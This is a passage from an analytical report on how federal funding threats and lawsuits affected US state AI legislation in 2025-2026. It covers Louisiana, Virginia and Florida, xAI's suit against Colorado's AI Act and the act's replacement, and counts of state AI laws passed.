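### Louisiana: broadband for rural parishes

Louisiana sponsors said they withdrew their AI bills because the bills could endanger the state's BEAD funds. State senator Jay Luneau, a Democrat, dropped SB 246, which would have regulated how insurance companies use AI, after learning of the risk. "We stand to lose a lot of money", he said, as quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *Louisiana AI Bills Halted After Trump White House Threatens BEAD Funding* (2026).

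Representative Vincent Cox, a Republican, withdrew two bills. One would have restricted commercial use of AI imitations of a musician's voice or likeness, and the other would have made employers disclose when they use AI to automate work. Governor Jeff Landry, also a Republican, had told Cox that the administration opposed the bills. "As much as I like my bills, our rural parishes need broadband," Cox said.

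Both men said they feared losing money, but a governor of Cox's own party had also passed the message on to him. Luneau's retreat is more telling because, as a Democrat, he had little reason to please the White House.

The fear may have been greater than the order justified, because the condition covers leftover funds, not the grants for building rural networks. At the time, though, NTIA had issued no guidance that would let a legislator check whether a bill counted as onerous, or even what the leftover money could pay for, so an official warning passed on by the governor was probably the best information Cox had.

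A lawsuit would have been a poor way to stop Luneau's bill because the federal McCarran-Ferguson Act of 1945 leaves insurance regulation largely to the states. The act protects state insurance laws from most arguments based on interstate commerce or general federal statutes. The funding threat still stopped that bill and the other two, none of which concerned the safety of frontier models.

Under the expected-value formula from earlier, a legislature facing a funding threat subtracts the chance of losing the grant multiplied by its size. The $21 billion averages about $375 million for each of the 56 states and territories in the programme. Even a 10% chance of losing an average share has an expected cost of $37.5 million, far more than a state would normally spend defending one law. A bill on insurers' software would have to be very valuable to outweigh that.

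A California legislator reacted the same way before Louisiana did. In June 2025, six months before the AI order, Assemblywoman Tasha Boerner withdrew a bill that would have required internet companies to offer a $15 monthly plan. She blamed new BEAD rules that put $1.86 billion at risk. Her bill had nothing to do with AI, which suggests that the grant itself gives the administration its influence, whatever a bill's subject.

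### Virginia and Florida

Virginia legislators tabled or killed more than a dozen AI bills during their 2026 session, partly out of concern for the same broadband money. Democrats controlled both chambers and the governor's office, so loyalty to the president can't explain the result. But many bills die in any session, and Virginia's legislature can carry bills over to the following year, which makes postponement easy when legislators disagree. Governor Youngkin had also vetoed an AI bill, HB 2094, in 2025, before the executive order existed. Virginia is reasonable evidence that the funding threat influenced debate, but not that it killed any particular bill.

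Florida is more awkward for the administration because the stalled bill came from a Republican governor. Ron DeSantis proposed a package of AI rules that included protections for children who use chatbots, and he openly defended the right of states to pass such laws. The state Senate approved a version, but the House did not take it up in the regular session. The House speaker, Daniel Perez, like the president, preferred to leave the subject to the federal government. But Perez and DeSantis had been quarrelling over the budget and immigration for more than a year, and the House might have blocked the bill even if the White House had said nothing.

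| State | Main fear or pressure | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Utah | Party pressure | Strong: a memo, private conversations and a halt within days |
| Louisiana | Lost funds | Strong: two sponsors said so publicly |
| Virginia | Lost funds, among other reasons | Moderate |
| Florida | Party pressure, mixed with a local feud | Weak |

None of the four cases is a clear example of a chilling effect in the sense used so far, because a lawsuit does not appear to have been the main fear in any of them. No sponsor quoted here mentioned being sued, and in Utah the White House did not raise the possibility in writing. The task force may still have contributed, since legislators who knew that the administration had set up a unit to sue states had more reason to take its other warnings seriously.

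### Republicans who objected

The pressure also drew opposition from within the president's party. More than 50 Republican state legislators, only a little over 1% of the roughly 4,000 nationwide, signed a letter objecting to federal interference with state AI laws. Signing carried some political risk, and others may have agreed without wanting to say so. Utah's Republican governor, Spencer Cox, also defended the states' role.

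NPR's *Trump wants a deadlocked Congress to move on AI* found Republican legislators continuing with their bills. Tracy Pennycuick, a Pennsylvania state senator who sponsored a bill requiring chatbots to have safeguards against encouraging self-harm, said she was only "mildly interested in what the federal government's doing" because it takes too long. Texas state senator Angela Paxton agreed that a patchwork of rules is generally undesirable, but wanted states to keep their power to legislate until a strong federal law exists.

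Both examples involve protection from chatbots, where the administration has been more cautious. The executive order recommends that Congress pass a preemption law that spares state child safety rules, and a White House official told NPR that the White House had never told a state it could not enact child safety protections. That is hard to reconcile with the Utah memo, which made no exception for the child-protection plans that HB 286 required. The administration may have objected only to the parts about frontier models, but in that case it could have asked Fiefia to remove those parts.

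### Whether the broadband condition is lawful

Congress often attaches conditions to grants to influence subjects it does not regulate directly. Under a few Supreme Court cases, the conditions must be clear enough for a state to know what it is accepting, must relate to the purpose of the grant, and must not be so costly to refuse that the state has no real choice. In *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987), the Court let Congress withhold 5% of certain highway funds from states that allowed people under 21 to buy alcohol.

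Applied to BEAD, these tests produce objections of unequal strength:

- **Authority.** This is probably the best objection. Congress wrote the 2021 broadband law without mentioning AI, and an agency cannot invent a condition that Congress has not authorised. In the first Trump administration the Justice Department tried to withhold police grants from cities that limited their cooperation with immigration officers. Most of the federal appeals courts that considered those conditions ruled against them, although the one covering New York upheld them.
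- **Notice.** States learned how much BEAD money they would get in 2023 and planned around it. The AI condition came more than two years later.
- **Relatedness.** The order tries to supply a connection by arguing that fragmented state AI rules threaten broadband projects and the growth of applications that need fast networks. Highway money and drunk driving are much more closely linked than rural cable and an insurer's software.
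- **Coercion.** This one looks weak. In 2012 the Court held that Congress could not threaten states with the loss of all their Medicaid money, which made up over 10% of an average state's budget. A one-off payment averaging $375 million is far smaller.

The states can also point out that in the summer of 2025, senators voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed moratorium on state AI laws, which its sponsor, Ted Cruz, had tied to broadband funding. Judges differ on how much weight to give a rejected proposal, but the vote makes it difficult to argue that Congress quietly gave the Commerce Department the same power four years earlier.

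The administration can point out that the 2021 law gives the head of NTIA discretion over other uses of leftover funds, and that the order applies the condition only as far as federal law allows. That discretion covers only how states spend the money, not which unrelated laws they may pass. The qualifying phrase protects the order from being struck down as written, but it does not protect a particular refusal of funds.

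Even a state with a good case can't do much with it yet, because courts generally decline to rule on a policy that an agency has not adopted. A state that sued before NTIA published its rules would risk dismissal. The day after Trump signed the order, Broadband Breakfast's *Uncertain Reactions to the Executive Order on AI and BEAD Non-Deployment Funds* (2025) reported that experts saw possible legal problems but that states were not certain to sue. NTIA's delay may be ordinary bureaucratic slowness, since the whole question of leftover funds has moved slowly, but it has left the threat in place without a policy that courts would generally review.

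### The case for one national rulebook

The administration argues that 50 sets of rules make compliance harder, "particularly for start-ups", in the words of the order. Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House science and technology office, told NPR that companies need certainty, which is "something only congress can provide".

There is a reasonable case for a single federal standard. The strictest large state can end up setting the rule for the whole country, although voters elsewhere had no say in it. Small companies find it harder than large ones to track dozens of bills a year. Some critics of the administration also accept the principle. Riki Parikh of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, told NPR that a federal standard is better than a patchwork of state laws, but thought the White House framework too weak to replace what states had done.

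The argument about start-ups fits some state laws better than others. A rule on hiring software can apply to thousands of small firms, while the frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois place their main duties on the largest developers. Those laws are also similar, and HB 286 would have been another like them.

Kratsios's point about certainty also counts against the methods used so far. Companies would know from a statute which rules apply, but they learn very little from a threat to withhold money over unnamed laws, because Utah's legislators could pass a bill like HB 286 next year and California's law is already in force. Tennessee's Republican attorney general, Jonathan Skrmetti, welcomed the White House framework but called the earlier plan for a ten-year ban on state AI laws "really, genuinely scary", because it would have removed anyone with the authority and the will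 to act.

### Hawaii and Michigan: two states that sued anyway

The Justice Department had used litigation purely as a threat before the AI order. On 30 April 2025 it sued Hawaii and Michigan to stop them from suing oil companies over climate change. These were an extreme form of pre-enforcement suit, because neither state had filed its case yet. The department argued that federal law, mainly the Clean Air Act, left no room for such claims, and that the claims would interfere with national energy and foreign policy.

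Hawaii sued several oil companies in state court the next day. Michigan's attorney general, Dana Nessel, sued in federal court in January 2026, accusing oil companies and their main trade association of conspiring to hold back cleaner energy. A federal judge dismissed the department's suit against Michigan at about the same time.

Hawaii was plainly not deterred. Michigan is less clear, because its case came nine months later and relied on antitrust law, while the department's complaint had targeted claims over the climate damage itself. Nessel may have chosen a theory that was easier to defend from the federal attack, or one that seemed more likely to win. At most, the federal suit affected the form and timing of Michigan's case.

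The comparison with AI bills has limits. A state's attorney general can sue without a majority in two legislative chambers, and a successful climate case could bring the state a lot of money, whereas a transparency law brings in none. Both states also had Democratic governors and attorneys general, who could gain politically from fighting the administration. In the formula, V was high, and F was zero because the challenger was the United States.

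Even so, Hawaii and Michigan went ahead in the climate dispute despite facing a federal complaint, while Louisiana's sponsors withdrew their bills over rules that NTIA had not written. Hawaii and Michigan differ most clearly from Louisiana and Utah in that the Justice Department had no comparable grant to use as leverage against them and no allies leading their governments.

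## Colorado's AI Act: sued, frozen and replaced

Colorado replaced its AI Act, SB 24-205, five weeks after xAI sued over it. The push to change the act began before the lawsuit, although the timing makes this look like the clearest success so far for a suit against a state AI law. The governor asked for changes on the day he signed the act, and a draft without its central duty was public three weeks before xAI sued.

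### Two years of trying to change the law

SB 24-205 covered AI systems that help make important decisions about people, such as who gets a job, a loan or a home. The House passed it 41–22 and the Senate 28–7, according to The Sum & Substance's *“With reservations,” Polis signs landmark AI regulation bill*. Industry groups including the Consumer Technology Association urged Governor Jared Polis, a Democrat, to reject it. He signed it "with reservations" and told industry to help refine it before it took effect, according to Bloomberg Government's *Sweeping Colorado AI Bill Signed by Governor as He Urges Changes* (2024).

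The dates below come mainly from xAI's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), the law firm McDermott's *Colorado AI law in flux* (2026) and the Colorado General Assembly's record, *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026).

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 17 May 2024 | Polis signs SB 24-205, which is to start on 1 February 2026 |
| 13 June 2024 | Polis, Attorney General Phil Weiser and the bill's sponsor, Senator Robert Rodriguez, say they want to revise it |
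| 5 May 2025 | Polis, Weiser, Denver's mayor and three members of Congress ask for a delay to January 2027 |
| August 2025 | A special session moves the start to 30 June 2026 and changes nothing else |
| Autumn 2025 | Polis convenes a working group on a replacement |
| 11 December 2025 | President Trump's executive order criticises the act |
| 17 March 2026 | The working group publishes a draft replacement |
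| 9 April 2026 | xAI sues |
| 24 April 2026 | The Justice Department joins the suit, and all sides ask for a pause |
| 27 April 2026 | A judge freezes enforcement |
| 1 May 2026 | Legislators introduce the replacement, SB 26-189 |
| 14 May 2026 | Polis signs it, to start on 1 January 2027 |

The two officials who would have had to defend the act were among its critics. Weiser, who alone had the power to enforce it, called it "really problematic" in August 2025. Polis supported a proposed ten-year federal ban on state AI laws, which Weiser and 39 other attorneys general opposed, according to the privacy group EPIC.

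### What xAI and the Justice Department claimed

xAI asked the court to declare the act unconstitutional and to stop Weiser from enforcing it against the company. It made four kinds of claim:

- **Free speech.** xAI said it would have to alter Grok so that its answers matched the state's views on subjects such as racial justice. It also objected to the disclosures the act required.
- **Interstate commerce.** The act applied whenever an AI system affected a Colorado resident. xAI, which has no office in the state, argued that Colorado was regulating business elsewhere and that the burden far outweighed any local benefit.
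- **Vagueness.** xAI said the act failed to define terms such as "high-risk artificial intelligence system" adequately, which left the attorney general to decide what they meant.
- **Equal protection.** The act exempted some efforts to increase diversity from its definition of discrimination.

xAI quoted Polis's and Weiser's criticisms in the first few pages of its complaint. A governor's doubts about a policy do not make a law unconstitutional, but they made the act awkward to defend in public.

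The Justice Department brought two counts, both based only on equal protection, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s ‘Algorithmic Discrimination’ Law* (2026). The first alleged that the act compelled discrimination. The department argued that because a company could be liable for an unintended statistical gap between groups, it would adjust its software by race or sex to close the gap, which in hiring would mean treating some applicants worse. The second alleged that the act's diversity exemption authorised discrimination.

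The exemption was narrower than the Justice Department (2026) suggested in its announcement, which described a carve-out for discriminatory algorithms designed to advance diversity. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) exempted systems used solely to expand "an applicant, customer, or participant pool". An employer could have used software to reach more women with a job advertisement, but the exemption did not clearly cover software that favored women in hiring. The compelled-discrimination count had a stronger basis, because the act did cover unintended effects on protected groups.

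The Justice Department could join the case because xAI had included an equal protection claim. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 lets the United States intervene in any equal protection case that the attorney general certifies as important to the public. Colorado did not object, and the judge admitted the department under that rule on the day it applied. It was the first time the department had intervened in a case against state AI rules, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law*.

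### An agreed freeze

Also on 24 April, xAI, the Justice Department and Weiser asked the court to pause the case and suspend enforcement. Magistrate Judge Cyrus Chung granted the request three days later. The docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser* gives the terms:

- The attorney general may not open an enforcement case, or even an investigation, over any violation that occurs up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for a preliminary injunction.
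- The same protection applies to any law replacing or amending SB 24-205 that the legislature passed in its 2026 session.
- xAI must file its request within 28 days after the state adopts final rules under whichever law is then in place.

xAI therefore got the whole act suspended without having to show that it was likely to win. Cooper, Weaver and colleagues (2026), in *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*, described the agreement as protecting xAI, but the order doesn't limit its protection to one company.

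Colorado avoided the cost of defending a law it expected to replace and a possible loss in court. But the state also made a concession when Weiser promised not to enforce a replacement law that did not yet exist.

SB 26-189 repeals the old act only from 1 January 2027, so the old act appears to have taken effect on 30 June 2026 and to remain in force for six months. Nobody can enforce it, because only the attorney general has that power and the order bars him from using it.

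### The old and new laws compared

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) covers much the same decisions as the old act but requires much less of companies. In both laws, a developer makes or substantially modifies an AI system and a deployer uses it to make decisions.

| Provision | SB 24-205 | SB 26-189 |
|---|---|---|
| Duty of care | Developers and deployers had to use reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination | None, though ordinary discrimination law still applies |
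| Impact assessments | Deployers had to complete one every year and within 90 days of a major change to the system | None |
| Risk management | Deployers had to run a regularly reviewed programme | None |
| Reports to the attorney general | Developers had to report discrimination risks within 90 days of discovering a problem | None |
| Notice before a decision | Deployers had to notify the person and describe the system and its purpose | Deployers must give a clear notice, which can be a prominent public posting or link |
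| Explanation of an unfavourable decision | The main reasons, how far AI contributed, and the type and source of the data | Within 30 days, a plain description of the AI's role and a way to ask for more |
| Human review | On appeal, "if technically feasible" | On request, "to the extent commercially reasonable" |

The new wording on human review gives companies more room to refuse it, because they can now argue that it would cost too much. Under the old wording, a company could refuse only if a person could not review the decision, or in some narrower circumstances.

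SB 26-189 is stricter in a few places. It defines meaningful human review as review by a trained person who has the authority to overturn the decision, looks at the evidence, and does not simply accept the software's output. It also voids contract terms that shift a company's liability for its own discrimination onto its supplier or customer. According to Priebe and Riley's *Colorado's AI Reset* (2026), it drops an exemption for businesses with fewer than 50 full-time employees.

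Until 2030, companies usually get 60 days to fix a violation before the attorney general can sue. The legislature gave his office $46,190 and 0.4 of a full-time position for the first year's work, so it evidently did not expect heavy enforcement.

Priebe and Riley, lawyers at Seyfarth Shaw, wrote that Colorado had shifted from regulating how companies build and test AI to regulating what they disclose. This was a substantial retreat because it removed the duty to prevent discrimination, which was the core of the 2024 act. People rejected by software now have to rely on older discrimination laws that were not written for AI.

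### Whether the lawsuit caused the rewrite

The timing is the best evidence that the suit helped get the act replaced. Legislators failed to fix the act in their 2025 regular session and again in a special session that August. They introduced a replacement within 22 days of the suit, and Polis signed it 13 days later. On 29 April, two days before the bill appeared, Cooper and colleagues wrote that the suit might prompt new efforts to amend the act.

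xAI also sued at a moment when legislators could still respond. It went to court 82 days before the act was due to start, far earlier than in its California and Minnesota suits, and noted in its complaint that nobody had yet introduced an amending bill and that the session would end in the second week of May. The company may simply have wanted a ruling in good time, but the date also suited anyone hoping to influence the legislature.

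Priebe and Riley concluded that the federal government's stance and the xAI case "unmistakably influenced the speed of the final sprint". They inferred this from the sequence of events, not from legislators' accounts. They also noted that the provisions Colorado removed match those the executive order had attacked, but they thought business pressure and the governor's working group were the main causes of the substantive changes.

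The working group's draft is the strongest evidence that xAI's suit did not cause the act's replacement. Rocky Mountain Voice, a regional outlet, reported that the version published on 17 March had already dropped the duty to avoid algorithmic discrimination. xAI sued 23 days later, so its suit cannot have caused that change, which was the most important one. The calendar also explains much of the rush. The session had to end by 13 May, the old act was due to take effect on 30 June, and legislatures often leave hard bills until the last fortnight.

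The replacement also had broader support than one would expect if legislators were simply giving in to xAI. The ACLU of Colorado, a disability rights coalition and the Colorado Technology Association all testified in favour on 5 May, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary for SB26-189* (2026). The state's Chamber of Commerce, Consumer Reports and a communications workers' union asked for amendments, and no witness is recorded as opposing it outright. The bill passed the Senate 34–1 and the House 57–6, far wider margins than in 2024.

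Rodriguez sponsored both laws. His co-sponsor, Senate President James Coleman, said the replacement reflected "years of work", according to Colorado Senate Democrats' *Senate Approves Legislation to Establish Colorado’s Regulatory Framework on Automated Decision-Making Technology*. Sponsors rarely credit a plaintiff for their bill, so his statement is weak evidence about whether the lawsuit prompted the replacement, but it fits the record since 2024.

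Fear of litigation does not seem to have guided the state more generally either. Weiser had filed or joined 80 lawsuits against the Trump administration by September 2026, according to the Colorado Attorney General's *Defending Colorado*, so he was willing to face the Justice Department in court over laws and programmes he valued. In May 2026 the legislature also passed a chatbot safety law, HB 26-1263, which makes operators estimate users' ages and protect teenagers from sexual content. Such rules are more open to a free speech challenge than most of SB 26-189, and xAI runs a chatbot. If xAI had frightened legislators, they probably would not have passed that bill.

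The threat of federal action is harder to rule out as an influence on the replacement than the lawsuit. The executive order criticised only one state law by name, Colorado's, and came out while the working group was still meeting. Legislators could not agree on a replacement in August 2025, but the working group had one by March 2026. Both the months of consultation and the federal threat came in between, and the public record does not show how much each contributed. Polis and Weiser had wanted a narrower law from the beginning, so the order more likely strengthened their position than changed it.

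The suit probably had a small effect on the speed of the rewrite and almost none on its scope. It may have made legislators, who had settled for a delay the year before, more likely to replace the law than to delay it again.

The freeze probably affected bargaining most. Until 27 April, the old act was due to take effect on 30 June if the talks failed, which gave businesses a reason to compromise. The freeze removed that reason, because failed talks would then have left the groups that preferred the old act with a law nobody could enforce. The effect was limited, though, because the working group had settled most of the bargain by March. The freeze was itself partly a result of the rewrite. Weiser cited the coming replacement when he agreed to it, according to Priebe and Riley, and the parties wrote that replacement into the terms of the freeze.

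Colorado is therefore a weak example of a chilling effect. The state weakened its law while facing a challenge, but its leaders had been trying to do so for other reasons for nearly two years.

### The lawsuit after the repeal

The case was still open on 16 November 2026, when the Clearinghouse last updated its docket. No judge had ruled on any of xAI's claims, and the only activity since April was a lawyer's withdrawal in October. xAI asked for its legal fees in the suit but had not filed a motion for them, and Colorado had paid none. If the case ends without a judgment, the state will probably owe no fees under *Lackey*.

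Enforcement of the new law may start well after the law takes effect. According to the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*, his office published draft rules on 11 August, held a hearing on 26 October and must adopt final rules by 1 January 2027. If it adopts them on the deadline, xAI's request for an injunction is due by 29 January. The state can never pursue violations that occur before the court rules on the request or in the 14 days afterwards, so companies could have months of immunity. The order does not cover what happens if xAI never files, in which case Colorado would presumably have to ask the judge to lift the freeze.

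Five months after the state abandoned the provisions that drew the lawsuit, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce was still pressing for concessions. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) wrote for the Chamber that companies should get more time, with no duties applying until at least twelve months after the final rules. Weiser's office had offered only to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations", and Crenshaw said this offer would not bind the office later.

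McDermott expected xAI and the Justice Department to challenge the replacement too, while EPIC thought the repeal might make some or all of the existing claims moot. SB 26-189 leaves little basis for the equal protection claims because it omits both the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination and the diversity exemption. If xAI drops its equal protection claim, the Justice Department loses its clearest right to take part in the case.

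xAI may also find it harder to show that the new law harms it. SB 26-189 excludes a general-purpose chatbot if nobody markets or intends it for important decisions about people and its terms of use prohibit such decisions. xAI could probably take Grok outside the law by meeting those conditions. But it told the court that recruiters can use Grok to screen CVs and mortgage brokers can use it to process documents, and it may not want to give up those customers.

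Jena Griswold won the November election to succeed Weiser, according to Law360's *What To Know About Colo. AG-Elect Jena Griswold*. She takes office in January 2027, at about the time xAI has to decide whether to continue the case.

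## Whether state AI lawmaking slowed overall

States enacted 109 AI laws in the first half of 2026, 12 fewer than in the first half of 2025. Only 29 states had passed one by 1 July, compared with 39 a year earlier. These counts come from *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (Babwah Brennen, 2026), by the director of New York University's Center on Technology Policy, which tallies these laws every year. The drop coincided with the White House campaign against state AI laws, but the legislative calendar explains part of it.

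### The counts

MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation for clients, has counted AI bills the same way since before the campaign began. Its *2025 State of State AI Policy* covers 2024 and 2025, and Longterm Wiki saved a March copy of its 2026 tracker. MultiState does not appear to have published a total for laws enacted in 2026, so the last two rows use the New York University figures.

| Measure | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
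|---|---|---|---|
| Bills introduced (MultiState) | 634 | 1,208 | 1,561 by March |
| Laws enacted, full year (MultiState) | 99 | 144 | – |
| Laws enacted by 1 July (Babwah Brennen) | – | 121 | 109 |
| States with a new AI law by 1 July (Babwah Brennen) | – | 39 | 29 |

By March 2026, state legislators had introduced more AI bills than in all of 2025, although that total may include unfinished bills from 2025, which 23 states allow to carry over. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a nonprofit that tracks these bills, said in June that introductions were up from the previous year, including among Republicans, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026).

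The fall in the number of states passing AI laws is less dramatic than it looks. MultiState's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Legislation* notes that Texas, Montana, Nevada and North Dakota hold regular sessions only in odd-numbered years. Those states could account for up to four of the ten missing states. Of the 21 states without a new AI law on 1 July, ten were still in session. Excluding those ten and the four without regular sessions leaves about seven that adjourned without passing an AI law. Other states, including Washington and Oregon, hold much shorter sessions in even years.

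A fairer comparison is with 2024, another even year, and it shows no decline. MultiState counted 99 laws in the whole of 2024. New York University counted 109 in six months of 2026. Its count ran about 10% higher than MultiState's in 2025, so the six-month total roughly matches that for all of 2024. California then added more. Its legislature passed fewer than half of the 96 AI bills it considered, and Governor Gavin Newsom had signed several by the 30 September deadline, according to MultiState's *Weekly Updates*. Texas legislators had filed more than 30 AI bills by late November for the session that opens in January 2027.

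The number of state AI laws grew by 45% from 2024 to 2025 but did not grow comparably in the first half of 2026, even though states were considering far more bills. Federal pressure may have stopped growth that would otherwise have continued. Counting laws can't rule that out, because nobody knows how many laws states would have passed without the order.

Totals also depend heavily on what counts as an AI bill. MultiState includes bills on study committees and driverless cars, as well as "right to compute" bills, which protect people's use of computing power from regulation. In March 2026, when MultiState counted 1,561 bills, the National Conference of State Legislatures counted just over 800, according to Free State Foundation's *State Lawmakers Are Not Waiting for Washington to Regulate AI* (2026). For 2025, Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI* (2025) counted only 210 bills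 likely to affect private companies directly, of which legislatures passed 20.

Most of the laws in the larger totals would have little effect on AI developers. Of the 144 that MultiState sorted for 2025, 67 dealt with deepfakes, 27 imposed no duties, 22 applied only to government agencies, and 28 put specific duties on private companies that develop or use AI. A handful of frontier safety bills could fail without noticeably changing the total, so the effect of the federal campaign is easier to see in the subjects states chose to legislate on.

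### Which subjects advanced and which stalled

Fourteen states passed laws on companion chatbots or similar products in the first half of 2026, eight under full Republican control and six under full Democratic control. Only California and New York passed such laws in 2025. Illinois was the only state to pass a frontier safety bill in the first half of 2026, though several others had considered one. Broad rules against algorithmic discrimination, like the one Colorado repealed, almost disappeared.

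The executive order recommended that Congress leave child safety laws alone, which gave legislators a subject they could regulate with less risk. Babwah Brennen thinks this may have softened the order's chilling effect, but that child safety would have attracted attention anyway. Reports linking chatbots to teenagers' suicides had already made the issue urgent.

Tennessee is better evidence that the order steered legislators, because one bill there, SB 2171, regulated both frontier models and companion chatbots. Its sponsor, Republican state senator Ken Yager, praised it to a Senate committee on 24 March as a bill that protects children. Two weeks later, after White House officials intervened, Yager supported an amendment that removed the frontier rules and kept the chatbot rules, according to MultiState's *Trump Administration Uses Federal Preemption to Block State AI Laws*. Axios' *White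 House leans on GOP states over AI rules* (2026) reported that White House officials also pressed Nebraska legislators over a Republican-led bill. Frontier rules stalled there while a chatbot law passed.

In Missouri, a bill by Republican state senator Joe Nicola on liability for AI harms stalled over the possible loss of about $900 million in broadband money. PYMNTS, a business news site, reported that Nicola was "offended that the president would threaten us" with a loss of funds over a bill meant to protect people.

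By September, MultiState judged that the federal threats had not worked, although it also blamed federal pressure and industry opposition for a stall early in the year. Both judgments can be right, since the stall was concentrated in the spring sessions and in frontier and liability bills. MultiState also said that the federal government had filed no lawsuits. The government had started none itself, but the Justice Department had joined xAI's case against Colorado in April.

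### How three frontier safety laws got through

California's SB 53 became law in September 2025, more than two months before the executive order, so the order cannot have shaped it. Its form owes more to Governor Newsom's 2024 veto of SB 1047, which would have required developers to take reasonable care against catastrophic harm. Newsom objected that the bill singled out the largest models whether or not anyone used them for something risky. A group of experts he convened then recommended transparency, and SB 53 followed that advice. It requires published risk assessments and incident reports and protects employees who report dangers, according to Center Forward (2026), a policy group. A duty to publish is harder to challenge as vague than a duty of care, so the change made the law legally safer, but Newsom's stated reasons concerned policy.

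New York narrowed its RAISE Act much more visibly. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December, just over a week after the executive order, once legislators had agreed to change it. New York governors often sign bills on the understanding that the legislature will amend them early the next year. The 2026 amendments dropped the ban on risky releases, cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million, limited the main duties to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and brought the text much closer to SB 53.

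Fear of a federal lawsuit may not have been Hochul's main reason for copying California's SB 53, although the timing suggests it and the ban on risky releases was the provision most open to a vagueness claim. She could have vetoed the bill, and copying SB 53 offered little protection from the Justice Department because the order treated California's approach as a problem too. Copying it did meet the industry's complaint about conflicting rules. Two Republican members of Congress, Gabe Evans and Nick Langworthy, still asked for the RAISE Act to be added to the list of federal targets, arguing that it made New York a "de facto national regulator", according to S&P Global.

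Illinois SB 315 is the best test of the order's power to deter, because the legislature passed it in May 2026, five months after the order. It passed 110–0 in the House and 52–5 in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Illinois Clears Landmark AI Safety Bill* (2026), so nearly every Republican voted for the type of bill the White House had killed in Utah. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues noted in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) that the law's annual independent audits go well beyond the California and New York requirements. The auditor checks whether a company follows its own safety framework, and Akerman observed that California and New York had no clear way to verify that.

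The industry was divided on the bill. According to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*, OpenAI first opposed it, then endorsed it as part of what the company calls "reverse federalism", in which similar state laws together form a national standard. That support probably made a lawsuit look less likely to legislators. NetChoice asked for a veto, with no apparent effect.

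One clause in Illinois's SB 315 looks like a response to federal preemption. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, a state agency must publish a list of federal requirements at least as strict as the Illinois ones, and a company can comply with those instead. This makes it harder to argue that a company cannot obey both state and federal law. However, California's 2025 law already had a narrower version for incident reports, so Illinois may have extended an existing idea.

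California then moved towards audits as well. In September 2026 it passed two bills that create independent verification organisations for frontier models and require AI auditors to register by 2029. Newsom also signed a "No Robo Bosses" bill, which bars employers from relying solely on software to discipline or fire someone. He had vetoed an earlier one in 2025. *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) describes the new ban as the only one of its kind in the country. Newsom therefore accepted more regulation of AI after the executive order than before it.

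### States that retreated and states that did not

The table compares seven states where legislators dropped or weakened prominent AI bills under federal pressure, or were reported to have done so, with four that kept passing them. Colorado fits neither group, because its leaders wanted a narrower law before the pressure began. The broadband column shows each state's 2023 BEAD grant per resident. The grants include money for building networks, which the order does not threaten.

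| State | Outcome | Party in control | BEAD grant per resident | Seats in legislature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Louisiana | Retreated | Republican | $300 | 144 |
| Missouri | Retreated | Republican | $280 | 197 |
| Nebraska | Retreated | Republican | $200 | 49 |
| Virginia | Retreated | Democratic | $170 | 140 |
| Tennessee | Retreated | Republican | $110 | 132 |
| Utah | Retreated | Republican | $90 | 104 |
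| Florida | Retreated | Republican | $50 | 160 |
| Illinois | Went ahead | Democratic | $80 | 177 |
| California | Went ahead | Democratic | $50 | 120 |
| Connecticut | Went ahead | Democratic | $40 | 187 |
| New York | Went ahead | Democratic | $30 | 213 |

Party control separates the groups best, with Virginia as the only exception. Broadband money also fits fairly well and helps explain Virginia, which has far more at stake per resident than the four states that went ahead. It does not explain Florida, where the House speaker sided with the president.

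A state's ability to defend a law in court is a poor explanation for which states passed AI laws. California and New York have very large legal departments, but so does Florida, and Connecticut passed SB 5 with a much smaller one. An attorney general's willingness to fight may matter more than the size of the legal staff. Keith Ellison of Minnesota and 25 other attorneys general from both parties asked Congress in September 2026 to regulate AI without taking away the states' oversight, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's *Attorney General Ellison calls on Congress to protect Americans* (2026).

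The number of legislative seats is also a poor guide. Session length is a more plausible influence, since Utah's session lasts only 45 days, while California's legislature meets for most of the year. In Axios' *White House puts red state AI laws under scrutiny* (2026), Melissa McKay of the Child First Policy Center, a Utah advocacy group, said the "mid-session attack memo" created enough confusion to doom HB 286.

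Eleven states are too few to separate these explanations, and the sample isn't random because it includes only states that journalists and trackers wrote about. The White House also chose to pressure Republican legislators, who were more likely to listen, so party control affected who was pressured as well as who yielded.

The differences are smaller across all the states. By July, 61% of states under full Republican control had passed any AI law, against 69% of those under full Democratic control. States with a new law had an average BEAD grant of $742 million, and the rest averaged $921 million. Nearly half of that gap came from California, which had not yet passed its 2026 laws. Counting California among the states with a new law changes the averages to about $780 million for that group and $874 million for the rest, although Babwah Brennen's article reverses the two figures. Neither party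 control nor broadband money clearly predicts whether a state will pass any AI law, though they may still predict whether it will pass one the White House dislikes.

### What legislators say about being sued

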